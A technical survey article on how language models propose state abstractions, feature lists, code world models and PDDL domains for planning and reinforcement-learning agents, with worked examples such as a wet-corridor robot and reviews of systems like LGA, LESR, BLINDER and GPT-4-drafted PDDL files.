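# Language models that choose state abstractions for planning and learning agents

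## What a state abstraction is and what the language model is asked to choose

A state abstraction is a simplified description of the situations an agent can be in, which keeps some distinctions between them and drops others. For example, a robot that carries parcels through a building might keep track of which corridor it is in but ignore the colour of the walls. Developers have usually written these descriptions by hand or derived them from data with special algorithms. Since 2023, researchers have also used language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. The language model then determines part of the agent's decision frame, meaning the states, actions and outcomes that the agent represents when it decides.

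### Markov decision processes, planners and learners

Most of the theory uses the Markov decision process, a mathematical description of a task in which an agent acts repeatedly and each action can change what comes next. *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman, 2017) lists its five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function, a reward function and a discount factor. The transition function T(s, a, s′) gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and the reward function R(s, a) gives the immediate reward. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less than earlier ones.

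A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state. To compare actions, researchers use the optimal action value Q*(s, a), which is the expected discounted reward from taking a in s and acting optimally ever after:

Q*(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) max Q*(s′, a′)

The sum is over possible next states s′, and the maximum is over next actions a′. In each state, an optimal policy picks an action with the highest Q*.

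A planner is an algorithm that searches for good actions inside a given model. David Abel's dissertation, *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), distinguishes planners, which receive T and R as input, from reinforcement learners, which start without them and improve through experience. Some learners estimate T and R from experience and then plan with those estimates. A language model that writes a simulator can supply estimates of T and R before the agent has much experience.

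Planning time grows polynomially with the number of states, which itself grows exponentially with the number of objects. Ten objects that can each lie in any of ten places have ten billion possible arrangements. A state abstraction is a function φ that maps each full state s to an abstract state φ(s), usually many to one, so that the planner has a smaller problem to solve. To act in the original problem, the agent computes φ(s) and takes the action that the smaller problem's solution prescribes for that abstract state.

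### When dropping a distinction is harmless

Abel and colleagues use a test problem called Upworld, a grid ten cells high and four wide in which the agent earns reward only at the top. The agent's column doesn't affect the value of any action, so merging each row into a single state cuts 40 states to 10 without hurting the agent's performance.

In 2006 Lihong Li, Thomas Walsh and Michael Littman sorted the conditions for merging two states into five, from the strictest to the loosest:

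- every action gives the same reward and the same chance of reaching each abstract state;
- every action has the same value under every policy;
- every action has the same value under optimal play;
- the best action is the same, and so is its value;
- the best action is the same.

An optimal plan for the abstract problem is also optimal for the full problem under every condition except the loosest, which requires only that merged states share a best action. Suppose two rooms each contain a chest, and the best action in either room is to open it, but one chest holds 100 coins and the other holds one. An abstraction that merges the rooms gives both a value of about 50. The agent will still open the chest once it is inside, but a planner at the fork outside will send it to whichever room is nearer, even if that room has only one coin.

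Learning is a little more demanding than planning. Walsh, Li and Littman report in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* that Q-learning, which updates estimates of action values from experience without building a model, converges to an optimal policy under the three strictest conditions. If merged states share only their best action and its value, the estimates may never settle unless the agent keeps its behaviour fixed while it learns, although the policy derived from them is still optimal. The paper also describes a small grid world with four variables, which are the coordinates X and Y, a colour and a counter. Requiring merged states to have equal action values keeps X, Y and colour, while requiring the same best action and value keeps only X and Y. Requiring only the same best action keeps just X. This is the smallest description, but planning with it produces a suboptimal policy,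 so compactness alone is a poor guide to the quality of an abstraction.

### How much a near miss can cost

In realistic tasks hardly any two states agree exactly. Abel and colleagues relax the condition on action values and merge two states when their Q* values differ by at most ε for every action. With rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1, they prove that the agent loses at most

2ε/(1−γ)²

in value, from any starting state, compared with optimal behaviour. The proof has three steps. Action values in the abstract problem lie within ε/(1−γ) of the true ones. An action that looks best in the abstract problem can therefore fall short of the truly best one by at most twice that, 2ε/(1−γ). The agent may repeat a mistake of this size at every step, and summing the discounted mistakes contributes another factor of 1/(1−γ).

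The guarantee is weak in practice. Abel and colleagues set γ = 0.95 in their experiments, so the largest value any state can have is 1/(1−0.95) = 20. With ε = 0.025, the bound on lost value is 0.05/0.0025, which is also 20. The theorem therefore allows a total loss of value even when the merged states' action values differ by only 0.125% of the maximum. Yet in their Taxi problem, where an agent drives passengers to their destinations, abstractions with ε between 0.02 and 0.025 shrank the state space and lost no value. Above 0.025, value dropped suddenly. Abel and colleagues attribute this to the structure of the task, because the agent collects no reward once a merge hides something it needs to reach the goal. In randomly generated problems with many near-optimal policies, value fell gradually instead.

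A better proof is unlikely to remove the problem entirely. Van Roy (2006), in *Performance Loss Bounds for Approximate Value Iteration with State Aggregation*, studied a closely related way of merging states, derived a bound with the same 1/(1−γ)² growth, and constructed decision processes that come arbitrarily close to it. Van Roy also found that the loss depends on how much weight each full state gets within its group. Weighting states by how often the resulting policy visits them removes one factor of 1/(1−γ), though no known algorithm reliably finds such weights.

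Errors in a model's transition probabilities compound in a similar way. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, compare the value of one policy in a true process and in a slightly wrong model of it. If γ = 0.99 and the model gets every reward right but sends 5% of the probability to the wrong next states at each step, the standard bound allows a value error of 495, even though values cannot exceed 100. Their replacement gives about 83, and they prove that it cannot be improved. In the worst case, then, a model that is 95% right at every step can still be wrong about most of a policy's value.

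### The corridor

A delivery robot can cross a corridor, for a reward of +10 if the floor is dry and −50 if it is wet, or take a detour, for a reward of +6 either way. The floor is wet 5% of the time.

A robot with a wetness sensor crosses when the floor is dry and takes the detour when it is wet, earning 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 6 = 9.8 on average. A robot whose abstraction merges wet and dry floors has to pick one route for both. Crossing earns an average of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 50 = 7 and the detour earns 6, so it always crosses. A robot whose model assumes the floor is always dry also crosses every time and averages 7, but its model predicts 10.

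The two robots without a sensor share the same φ but use different weights. In Abel and colleagues' definitions, the reward of an abstract state is a weighted average over the full states inside it, and the weights only have to add up to one. Weights of 0.95 and 0.05 give a reward of 7 for crossing, and weights of 1 and 0 give 10. The difference does not matter until the alternatives change. If the reward for the detour were 8, the robot with the accurate weights would switch to it, while the always-dry robot would keep crossing and get an average of 7.

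An omission is an error in which the abstraction or model leaves out a distinction or rule that affects the best action. Both robots make this error, but the always-dry robot's is easier to detect because its rewards will eventually contradict its forecast. The other robot forecasts an average reward of 7 and gets it, so its average doesn't reveal that it could gain 2.8 more per trip, and it can attribute the occasional −50 to chance. Whether leaving out wetness counts as an omission also depends on the other actions available. If the detour's reward were −60, crossing would be best even on wet days, and a robot could ignore whether the floor was wet without losing any reward.

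Choosing a frame is itself a decision with its own payoffs. If the sensor reduced the payoff by 3 per trip, the robot without one would be the better design. But anyone who works that out has to represent wetness, and so uses a larger frame than the one being evaluated. Savage's small worlds, which are simplified decision problems that stand in for the full one, have the same difficulty, which could lead to a regress of deciding how to decide.

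### What the language model writes

Konidaris (2019) argues that an agent meant to solve many kinds of problem needs rich senses and a large repertoire of movements, yet many tasks are feasible only in a formulation made for that task. Data alone may not identify that formulation. In *Abstraction Selection in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Kulesza and Singh (2015) study how to choose the level of abstraction when data are scarce, since a coarse description is quick to learn but may be wrong, and a fine one is accurate only after a lot of experience. Calculating the abstraction is a worse option, because finding out which states share their action values generally requires solving the full problem first, which defeats the purpose. Abel and colleagues did this to build the abstractions in their experiments.

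A language model can guess what is relevant to a task without solving it first or needing much data from it, because the model's training text contains plenty about robots, parcels and wet floors. The corridor example illustrates several forms this guess can take.

| Form of output | A version for the corridor | How wetness goes missing |
|---|---|---|
| Feature list | robot's position; floor wet or dry | the list stops at position |
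| Predicates (true-or-false statements about objects) | at(robot, corridor); wet(corridor) | there is no "wet" predicate |
| PDDL domain model | action "cross", allowed only if the corridor is not wet | "cross" lacks that precondition |
| Code world model | a function that returns −50 for crossing a wet floor and +10 otherwise | the function always returns +10 |
| Probabilistic program | a random draw makes the floor wet with probability 0.05, then the program computes the payoff | there is no draw |

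A feature list is the simplest of these, and in language-guided abstraction it specifies which objects and colours a learner should look at. Predicates add structure. *Abstraction Generation for Generalized Planning with Pretrained Large Language Models* (2026) prompts a language model for Boolean features, which hold if some object satisfies a logical formula, and numerical features, which count the objects that satisfy one. It then uses a further prompt to get abstract versions of the starting states, goals and actions in terms of those features.

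PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, also records what each action requires and what it changes. *Learning Abstractions for Hierarchical Planning in Program-Synthesis Agents* (2026) gives the language model the raw state of a grid game and asks for a "minimal PDDL domain and problem file" that will let the agent win. The same system has separate prompts for predicates written in Python and for a low-level world model, so one agent can use several of these forms at once.

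The request for a minimal file is in tension with the need for a sufficient one. *Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions* (Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) explains that the learner needs more demonstrations when the abstraction includes a superfluous feature, and that the policy fails when a necessary feature is missing. Where that holds, telling a language model to be brief pushes it toward the worse mistake of leaving out a necessary feature.

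To build a code world model, the language model writes a program that computes the next state, the legal actions and the reward. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with prompting a language model to predict each next state itself. Code gives the same answer every time, and anyone can inspect or rerun it, but each environment needs a new program and must have rules that code can express. A probabilistic program is also code, but it uses random draws to represent what the agent does not know, so running it yields a distribution over outcomes.

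### From proposal to plan

Most of the systems follow the same sequence. The language model proposes an abstraction or world model, and an acceptance test checks it. If the proposal passes, a planner searches inside it or a learner trains on it. If it fails, the error message or failed prediction usually goes back to the language model for another attempt. The test may check whether a file parses, whether a program reproduces recorded state changes, or whether the resulting plan reaches the goal. Li and colleagues point out that, in work on generating whole environments as code, each method of checking is specific to one domain, and the field has no transferable standard for calling such an environment correct.

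The language model does more in some systems than in others. *Learning Planning Abstractions from Language* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes PARL, a robot system in which the language model only turns instructions into symbols such as "pick-up", "red" and "plate". Neural networks trained on demonstrations, including failed ones, then learn the state abstraction, what each action does to an abstract state, and when the action is feasible. A tree search does the planning.

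How well an acceptance test catches an omission depends on which cases it contains. Suppose the test for the corridor compares a proposed simulator with 20 recorded crossings. The chance that none of them involved a wet floor is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, and the always-dry program would then pass with a perfect score. It takes 59 crossings to bring that chance below 5%. Once the record includes a wet crossing, a deterministic program without a wetness variable cannot fit it, because the same state and action lead to both +10 and −50. A probabilistic program without that variable can still fit the record very well by treating the two outcomes as random.

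## Choosing which features a learner sees

A language model can change a learner's input by removing features that look irrelevant to the task, at the risk of omitting one that matters, or by computing new features and adding them, which avoids that risk. Peng and colleagues' language-guided abstraction (LGA) removes features by hiding parts of a robot's camera image. *LLM-Empowered State Representation for Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) adds features with a system called LESR, which appends calculated quantities to a list of sensor readings.

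### How language-guided abstraction works

The robot learns by behavioural cloning, which means training a policy to reproduce the actions in recorded demonstrations. A few demonstrations often fit several tasks. If a person steers a robot to pick up an orange and bring it to someone, the task could be to grab any object, to grab an orange, or to hand over an orange. LGA uses a written instruction, such as "bring me a fruit", to narrow this down in three steps:

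1. Software turns the image into a text list of features, such as the type, colour and position of each object.
2. GPT-4 selects the features that are relevant to the instruction.
3. An image editor produces a mask, in which every pixel of a relevant object is 1 and every other pixel is 0.

In the second step, GPT-4 receives the instruction, a full list of object types and colours, and a question about one candidate at a time, such as whether the target object could be a bowl or could be dark red. It reasons step by step and ends with yes or no. The simulated environment has 29 object types and 81 colours or textures, so a single instruction can take 110 questions.

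The policy π then trains on the masks, by minimising

L = E[ ‖π(f(s, ℓ)) − a‖² ]

Here s is the image, ℓ is the instruction, f(s, ℓ) is the mask and a is the demonstrated action. The average is over all the demonstrations. Ordinary goal-conditioned cloning minimises ‖π(s, ℓ) − a‖² instead, so its network must learn both what the words refer to and how to move. In LGA, the instruction affects only the mask, and the policy gets no text. A policy that has learned to fetch the highlighted object for "bring me a tomato" can respond to "bring me an apple" without more training, because only the highlighting changes.

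A binary mask also limits what an instruction can convey. "Put the red block on the blue one" and "put the blue block on the red one" would give the same mask, since both blocks are relevant to both instructions. In LGA's sweeping tasks, the block to sweep and the pan to avoid both have the value 1, so the policy can tell them apart only by their outlines. Peng and colleagues suggest that graded maps, which could mark areas to avoid, might work better.

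### Results in simulation and on a robot

The main experiments use VIMA, a simulated tabletop with a robot arm, viewed from above. In nine of the 13 scenarios the arm picks up an object and places it elsewhere, in two it rotates an object, and in two it sweeps an object around an obstacle. The instructions range from "bring me the red heart" to "bring me a consonant with a warm color on it". Peng and colleagues trained a separate policy for each scenario on 10 to 50 demonstrations and tested it on 20 states. LGA had a higher success rate than behavioural cloning at every number of demonstrations. One of the cloning baselines also received the outlines of all the objects, so outlines alone don't explain the difference.

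For a comparison with human judgement, eighteen participants wrote the feature lists themselves in one condition and corrected GPT-4's lists in the other. Policies based on GPT-4's uncorrected lists did about as well as policies based on the corrected ones, and both kinds of list took significantly less of the participants' time than lists written from scratch. Part of the time saved was clerical work, because participants writing their own lists had to type or paste every texture that contains a warm colour.

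Two further experiments changed the conditions between training and testing. In the first, the test scenes might have pink targets after training with red and blue ones, or contain an extra distracting object. After 50 demonstrations, policies with masks performed better than a version of cloning that adds noise to the demonstrations for robustness. A policy that received the relevant features only as text did worse than those with masks, which suggests that locating the objects in the image matters as well as naming them. In the second, each training scene contained one candidate object, such as a tomato or an apple, and the test scenes contained both. LGA again did better than cloning, on familiar instructions and on new ones such as "bring me a fruit".

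Peng and colleagues also tried LGA on Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm, which had to bring someone a fruit and throw away a drink after one demonstration of each task. They report that the robot completed both tasks consistently but give no success rate. Most failures occurred because the captioning software detected an object but described it badly. If a caption calls a target orange a ball, for example, GPT-4 can remove the orange even when it answers every question sensibly.

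The simulated experiments avoid this problem because the simulator supplies perfect outlines and labels. They therefore test how well GPT-4 selects from a correct list, which is only one of the three steps.

Three of the authors wrote the "true" feature lists behind the test scenes, and some of their choices are debatable. Their list of consonants leaves out T, although it was available and GPT-4 included it. Their list of things to drink water out of includes a pan, which GPT-4 left out, so a mask built from GPT-4's list would erase the pan and leave the policy with no target. GPT-4's lists are also inconsistent, perhaps because it judged each candidate separately. For example, it counted dark red and green stripes as having a warm colour, but not red and green stripes.

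It is also hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from the masks, because the researchers used the proposed feature lists to generate the training tasks, drawing target objects and textures from each list. A better list therefore gave the learner more suitable training tasks as well as a cleaner image.

### Keeping the raw image as a safeguard

One variant, LGA-S, gives the policy both the mask and the original image. Peng and colleagues call this more conservative, because the image still contains anything that GPT-4 wrongly removes. In tests with changed colours and extra objects, policies with and without the original image were both more robust than cloning, so including it seems to reduce robustness only slightly, if at all.

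It's less clear how much protection the safeguard offers. Those tests mostly varied details the policy should ignore, but the safeguard matters when the mask hides something the policy needs. Even then, the demonstrations have to show that the hidden feature affects which action is right. For example, if every demonstration crosses a dry corridor, a robot won't learn to avoid a wet one, even with the full image.

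It is also unclear which inputs the standard version used. The main text describes a network that processes only the mask, but the appendix describes one that processes the image and the mask together. If the appendix is right, the main results already include the safeguard.

### Preferences that the instruction leaves out

Instructions are often incomplete. Suppose a person tells a robot to throw away a can. In one scene, the person steers it straight over a shirt on the floor, and in another, around a drill. Neither object is relevant to the instruction, so LGA hides both. The two scenes have the same mask, but the person acted differently in them, which is evidence that the mask leaves something out.

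*Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (Peng, Bobu and colleagues, 2024) turned this into a method called PLGA. It searches for pairs of demonstrations that have identical masks but clearly different movements. For each pair, it tells GPT-4 which features the two scenes share and which differ, and asks what preferences could explain the change. GPT-4 gives each answer a confidence score, with the scores adding up to 1. If the scores are concentrated enough on one answer, the system adopts it. Otherwise, it asks the user. GPT-4 then selects features again with the preference in the prompt. Given a preference for avoiding electronics, it restores the drill and adds a laptop that appeared in no demonstration.

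This acceptance test is an improvement on LGA, which has none unless a person edits the list. But the test can detect a missing distinction only if the demonstrations include both sides of it. In the simulated experiments they always did, with the relevant feature present in ten demonstrations and absent in another ten.

Across nine simulated tasks, PLGA tended to do better than LGA and plain cloning, but the difference was statistically significant in only four. Each policy was tested on only five states, and Peng, Bobu and colleagues say that more trials may be necessary. In a separate study, 12 participants found that describing a preference in a sentence took less effort than editing a feature list, and policies that used their answers outperformed LGA without human input. A Spot robot learned to avoid laptops after seeing a demonstration that avoided a drill. The failures were again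 mostly captioning errors, which a better model of preferences cannot fix.

PLGA makes only one correction. *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (2024) describes a method that repeats the process to learn reward functions. In each round, the method prompts a language model for features that the current reward function lacks, fits a new function, and checks whether that function explains the demonstrations.

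### Adding computed features with LESR

LESR addresses a different problem. In the control tasks that Wang and colleagues study, the state is already a short list of numbers, such as joint angles and velocities, but the list doesn't relate these numbers to the task. Their introductory example is a maze in which the agent receives its own coordinates and those of its target. A language model adds the distance between them, and the agent learns faster. The distance can be calculated from the coordinates, so it adds no information, but the agent's network no longer has to learn the calculation.

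The full procedure goes as follows:

1. GPT-4 reads a description of the task and of each number in the state, then writes two Python functions. One computes extra features and appends them to the state. The other uses those features to compute a bonus reward.
2. The system samples six such pairs of functions and trains an agent with each for 800,000 steps, using a standard learning algorithm called TD3.
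3. It records how well each agent did. It also records a Lipschitz constant for each feature, which is the largest change in reward per unit of change in that feature.
4. GPT-4 analyses these results, suggests improvements and writes six new pairs.

After three rounds, a new agent trains for a million steps with the best pair. GPT-4 is not used while an agent is training or acting.

A low Lipschitz constant means that the reward changes smoothly with a feature, which should make learning easier for a network. In the Ant task, where a four-legged body must walk forward, the constant fell from 560 for the original state to 168 for the generated features. But the constant is an imperfect measure of relevance because it depends on units. Multiplying every feature by ten divides the constant by ten without making the features more informative. The paper's bound on lost value stays the same, because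 it multiplies the constant by the largest distance between two states, which also grows tenfold.

Compared with TD3 alone, LESR's reported gains are 29% in reward on five MuJoCo tasks, in which simulated bodies walk, hop or swim, and 30 percentage points in success rate on six Gym-Robotics tasks, which include mazes and object manipulation. Wang and colleagues also tested versions of LESR with parts removed, and EUREKA, an earlier system in which a language model writes only the reward function.

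| System | MuJoCo reward compared with TD3 | Gym-Robotics success compared with TD3 |
|---|---|---|
| Full LESR | +29% | +30 points |
| Without the added features | +21% | +6 points |
| Without the bonus reward | +24% | +8 points |
| Without feedback | +3% | +10 points |
| EUREKA | −2% | +8 points |

The gains varied widely between tasks. Swimmer improved by 93%, and the other four MuJoCo tasks by an average of 13%. In FetchPush, where a robot arm pushes a block to a target, success rose from 7% to 91%. Most of that gain came from the features, which reached 78% alone, compared with 6% for the bonus alone. The bonus mattered more in three mazes, where it succeeded alone in 6% to 15% of attempts and the features alone never succeeded. In Ant, the features alone gave a gain of 52%, more than the full system's 23%.

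In MuJoCo, removing the bonus makes little difference, and neither does removing the added features from the policy's input. It is therefore uncertain whether the features are the main source of improvement, as Wang and colleagues conclude from the bonus result. The importance of feedback is also uncertain, because the full system sampled 18 pairs of functions and the version without feedback sampled 10. Some of the difference in their results may come from having more candidates to choose from.

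The search trains eighteen agents for 800,000 steps each, a total of 14.4 million steps before the final million steps of training begin. The comparison with TD3 leaves out these search steps. Reusing the functions would spread the search steps over more agents. Without any further search, the functions found with TD3 raised average Gym-Robotics success by 34 points for one other learning algorithm and 20 points for another.

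The generated code for Swimmer contains mistakes. One function copies an entry from the state and labels it as the distance moved, but uses the same entry as a velocity when it computes kinetic energy. Another adds gravitational potential energy, although the swimmer moves in a two-dimensional pool. Because these features are added to the original state, a learner can give them little weight and still use the original state. When Wang and colleagues removed the original state and kept only the generated features, performance fell.

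### Why added features cannot restore missing information

LESR computes its features with a fixed function F of the state s, and the agent receives (s, F(s)) as input. Two situations with the same s therefore have the same F(s), and the agent still can't distinguish them. For the delivery robot without a wetness sensor, GPT-4 could write functions for the distance to the corridor, the robot's speed or its kinetic energy, but none would reveal the water. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that deriving features only from the existing state may be a limitation when the agent cannot observe everything.

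LESR adds features without merging any states, so strictly speaking the result is not a state abstraction. The added features make a good policy easier to learn but do not change the best achievable performance. A badly chosen bonus reward, however, can make a different policy appear best.

An agent needs another sensor or a record of its earlier observations to recover information that its current state lacks. For example, a robot that passed a leaking pipe a minute ago can still take the leak into account if it stored that observation.

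### Selecting what a language-model actor reads

*Selective Perception* (Nottingham, Razeghi and colleagues, 2023) reverses the roles in LGA. Its system, BLINDER, uses a learned value function to select the text that a language model reads before it acts. The state is a set of true sentences, such as "You see a stairs down very near east." BLINDER starts with an empty description and repeatedly adds the sentence that most increases the estimated value, stopping when no sentence increases it. During training, a description earns a higher reward when it makes the language model more likely to choose an expert's action.

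BLINDER's training data for NetHack, a dungeon game, consisted of only 25 expert demonstrations. On average, BLINDER removed 83% of the sentences in a description, and it improved the language model's performance by up to 150% over the full version. It was trained with a small model but also worked with GPT-3.5, where it beat both full descriptions and another language model's summaries on three of five test tasks. Those summaries sometimes contained errors, such as claiming that the player had an apple that was still on the ground. BLINDER only selects from true sentences, so it can't introduce such errors, though it can leave out something important.

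In *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents*, Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues (2026) apply a related idea to an agent's memory. Agents based on language models usually reread their whole history at every step. In this method, a language model writes and revises programs that update a compact memory from the previous memory, the last action and the new observation. The goal is a short memory that lets the agent succeed nearly as often as it does with its full history. This requirement is looser than matching the agent's behaviour, since there may be several ways to complete a task.

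The programs cut the average input by up to 71% in ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, and by up to 57% in ScienceWorld, which involves simple experiments. The success rate was 1.7 percentage points higher than with the full history, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.8 to +5.3. Unlike LESR's functions, the memory can keep a fact that is no longer visible. But once a program discards something, the agent cannot look it up again, and an average success rate may not reveal the loss of a detail that matters only in rare cases. Chittepu and colleagues define sufficiency relative to one fixed agent, so a memory that works for one language model may leave out something that another needs.

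### How the 2024 results have held up

Later work supports the finding that highlighting relevant objects helps robots, but several systems no longer rely on a mask alone. *PEEK* (2025) uses a vision-language model to predict a mask and a path for the robot to follow. In a cube-stacking task, the original policy often put the cubes in the wrong order, a mistake that a mask showing both cubes does little to prevent. The mask and path together raised success by 40.1 points, 20.8 points more than the mask alone.

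*ResCue* (Tang, Shao and colleagues, 2026) keeps the whole image and adds the mask as a cue, much as LGA-S does. Average success across 15 simulated tasks was 56.5%, compared with 33.1% for the same kind of policy without the cue. This is good evidence for adding a mask, though it doesn't measure how much harm deleting the rest of the image would have done. *Masked IRL* (2025) applies the mask during training instead. GPT-4o marks which parts of the state matter to an instruction, and training penalizes the learned reward function for responding to the others. If GPT-4o wrongly marks something as irrelevant, the reward function learns to ignore it, which has much the same effect as deleting it from the input.

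Other researchers get the mask from different sources. In *CIVIL* (2025), the human teacher names the relevant objects and places markers on them. *TransMASK* (2026) learns from the demonstrations what to hide.

Perception remains a weak point. In one experiment, *LENS* (2026) removes clutter from an image before passing it to a robot policy, but the simulator supplies the exact location of every object. *LENS* also selects the objects only once, at the start, because the tasks are short.

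*LERO* (2025) extends LESR's approach to teams of agents, using a similar loop to write their observation and reward functions. *LLM-Driven Composite Neural Architecture Search for Multi-Source RL State Encoding* (2025) has the language model design the network that processes the state. The closest successor to LESR is LIMEN, described in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (Jaswal, Baghel and Chopra, 2026). In LIMEN, Claude Sonnet 4.6 writes a reward function and a program whose output is all the agent observes, so it can remove information as well as compute new features. To decide which candidates to keep, LIMEN trains agents with each of 30 and measures how often they complete the task.

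LIMEN's best candidates reached success rates of 99%, 99% and 85% on three grid-world tasks, and 45% and 48% on two robotics tasks. Searching only for a reward function gave 19% and 1% on the two harder grid tasks, and searching only for an observation function gave 0% on a task in which a robot arm follows a moving target. This agrees with LESR's finding that how much features and rewards matter depends on the task. LIMEN's programs also have an advantage over LESR's because they read the simulator's internal variables, while the default observation in the grid tasks covers only a seven-by-seven area around the agent. Some of the improvement may therefore come from this extra information, which a robot outside a simulator would need sensors to obtain.

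## Writing a planning domain in a formal language

Unlike a learning agent, a classical planner relies on rules that someone wrote down. When a language model writes those rules in PDDL, the predicates determine which situations count as different states, and the preconditions and effects determine how actions lead from one state to another. The model can leave out something necessary in either part.

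The domain file contains the types of object, the predicates and the actions. A separate problem file lists the particular objects, the goal and the facts that hold at the start. Planners treat any fact missing from the starting list as false.

### A missing precondition

This action lets a one-armed robot pick up an item from a table:

```
(:action pick-up
  :parameters (?x - item)
  :precondition (and (on-table ?x) (clear ?x) (hand-empty))
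  :effect (and (holding ?x) (not (on-table ?x)) (not (hand-empty))))
```

The variable ?x can stand for any item, and "clear" means that nothing is on top of it. The planner represents a state s as the set of facts that are true. It can use the action if s contains all three preconditions, and the next state is then

s′ = (s \ D) ∪ A

where D contains the facts that the action makes false and A the facts that it makes true.

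Suppose a plate is on the table with a cup on top, and the goal is to hold the plate. With the correct file, the planner has the robot lift the cup, put it down and then pick up the plate. If the file omits the precondition "clear", the planner only has the robot pick up the plate. A plan checker that uses the same file accepts this plan, but the real robot knocks over the cup.

Removing a precondition never makes a valid plan invalid, because the effects of every action stay the same. The planner therefore doesn't report an error. The omission also allows shortcuts, which a planner that minimises the number of steps will choose. Testing the domain against successful plans can't expose the error either, since they all remain valid. The test needs an example that should fail, such as lifting a plate from under a cup. An unnecessary precondition is easier to notice because it rules out correct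 plans, and sometimes the planner finds no plan at all.

### Drafting the file one action at a time

*Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models* (Guan, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2023) uses GPT-4 to write the domain file and a classical planner to find plans. GPT-4 writes one action at a time. Each prompt contains general instructions, two sample actions from a block-stacking domain, descriptions of the robot, its limits and the action, and the predicates defined so far. GPT-4 returns the action's parameters, preconditions and effects, along with any new predicates, each explained in English. The predicate list starts empty, so GPT-4 defines all the predicates used to describe states.

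After the last action, the system goes through every action again with the full list of predicates. This helps because a predicate invented for one action can matter to an earlier one. For example, GPT-4 may not account for a cabinet being closed until it has written the action for opening furniture.

VAL, a program that validates PDDL, then checks the draft for basic syntax errors, and GPT-4 uses its messages to correct them. For other mistakes, GPT-4 translates the actions into English, a person comments on them, and GPT-4 edits the file. In one case, the person pointed out a missing effect: the robot can no longer pick up an item after mashing it.

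Guan and colleagues ran the experiments in May 2023 on a household domain of their own and two domains from planning competitions. Graduate students who knew PDDL marked every correction the drafts needed. A literal in the table is a predicate or its negation.

| Domain | Actions | Parameters and literals | GPT-4 errors | GPT-3.5 Turbo errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household | 22 | 271 | 53 | at least 218 |
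| Logistics | 6 | 54 | 2 | 38 |
| Tyreworld | 13 | 108 | 4 | at least 94 |

Three of GPT-4's 59 errors were syntax errors, and the other 56 were factual errors, such as missing preconditions and effects. The count excludes simpler syntax errors that scripts had already caught. GPT-4 corrected all 56 factual errors after 59 comments. A person had to repeat one comment, and GPT-4 twice introduced a new error while correcting an old one.

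The household draft had about 2.4 errors per action, compared with 0.3 in the other two domains combined. Its physical constraints were stricter, and GPT-4 may also have seen the competition domains during training, since they had been public for years.

The plate and cup example resembles one of the errors in the household draft. When GPT-4 wrote the action for picking up an object from furniture, it ignored the possibility that other objects were stacked on top. It had already created the necessary predicates for the stacking action, so the state abstraction included the distinction, but the pick-up action didn't use it.

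With the corrected files, the planner Fast Downward solved 95% of 27 household tasks and 100% of 21 logistics tasks. It failed only when GPT-4 had mistranslated the user's goal. GPT-4 planning on its own solved 15% of the household tasks and none of the logistics tasks. When it could revise its plans up to eight times, using error messages based on the corrected files, it solved 48% and 33%. Because experts had already removed the errors they found in the PDDL files, these results don't show how often a plan based on GPT-4's uncorrected draft would have worked.

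Even after correction, the existing predicates could not express the order specified in a few household instructions, such as bringing a fork before a plate. GPT-4's own plans all followed the order, though some were not executable. Fast Downward also produced physically possible but odd actions, such as leaving a knife on a toaster. The reviewers had looked for errors in what actions require and change, and a file can be correct in both respects and still omit people's preferences. The experiments also assumed that the robot knows which predicates hold at the start. Determining this from images is a separate problem.

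Later work tried to remove the need for expert comments. Mahdavi, Aoki and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Environment Interaction for Automated PDDL Generation and Planning*, used feedback from the environment to revise the files and solved 66% of tasks on average, compared with 29% when GPT-4 planned directly. The method requires an environment where failed attempts are acceptable.

### Syntax errors and semantic errors

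A syntax error breaks the rules of PDDL, for example by using an undeclared predicate or an object of the wrong type. Software can find it without information about the task. A semantic error is a legal statement that misdescribes the task, such as a pick-up action that omits "clear". Finding one requires a person who knows the task, a test plan with a known result, or an attempt to carry out a plan.

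*Text2World* (2025) introduced a benchmark of hundreds of domains for measuring both kinds of error. Models trained to reason with large-scale reinforcement learning did best, but even they had limited success. *Agent2World* (Hu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) tested a team of language-model agents on 103 of these domains. One agent searches the web for missing background knowledge, and another writes the file. Two more test the file, one by writing unit tests and the other by attempting tasks in the simulated world, and the writing agent revises it using their reports.

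The benchmark uses the F1 score to compare each part of a generated file with a reference. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of generated items that are in the reference) and recall (the share of reference items that the model generated). The table gives the results for GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025.

| Method | Files that run | Average F1 | F1 for predicates | F1 for preconditions |
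|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no feedback | 45.5% | 38.5% | 45.0% | 33.9% |
| Up to three corrections from a validator | 78.2% | 60.1% | 73.4% | 49.3% |
| Agent2World | 93.1% | 75.4% | 87.2% | 63.7% |

Most of the improvement in F1 seems to come from more files running. A file that doesn't run apparently scores zero, since a Llama model that produced no working files got 0% on every part. If so, dividing average F1 by the share of working files gives the average for working files alone, which is 85% for a single attempt and 81% for Agent2World. This doesn't mean that the agents made the rules worse, because the extra working files may come from harder domains. But it gives little sign that working files became more accurate.

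Training had a similar effect. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model on successful runs of their system, which raised the model's share of working files from 27.7% to 44.6% but its F1 for preconditions only from 16.4% to 17.4%. Examining the remaining errors by hand, they found that successive revisions removed mistakes of form, so mistakes about how actions change the state made up a growing share of those that remained.

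F1 is also a limited measure of semantic quality, because a correct file can organise the same task differently and score badly. The benchmark's prompts already describe the predicates, as Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues (2026) point out in *PDDLCoder*, and this probably contributes to the high predicate scores.

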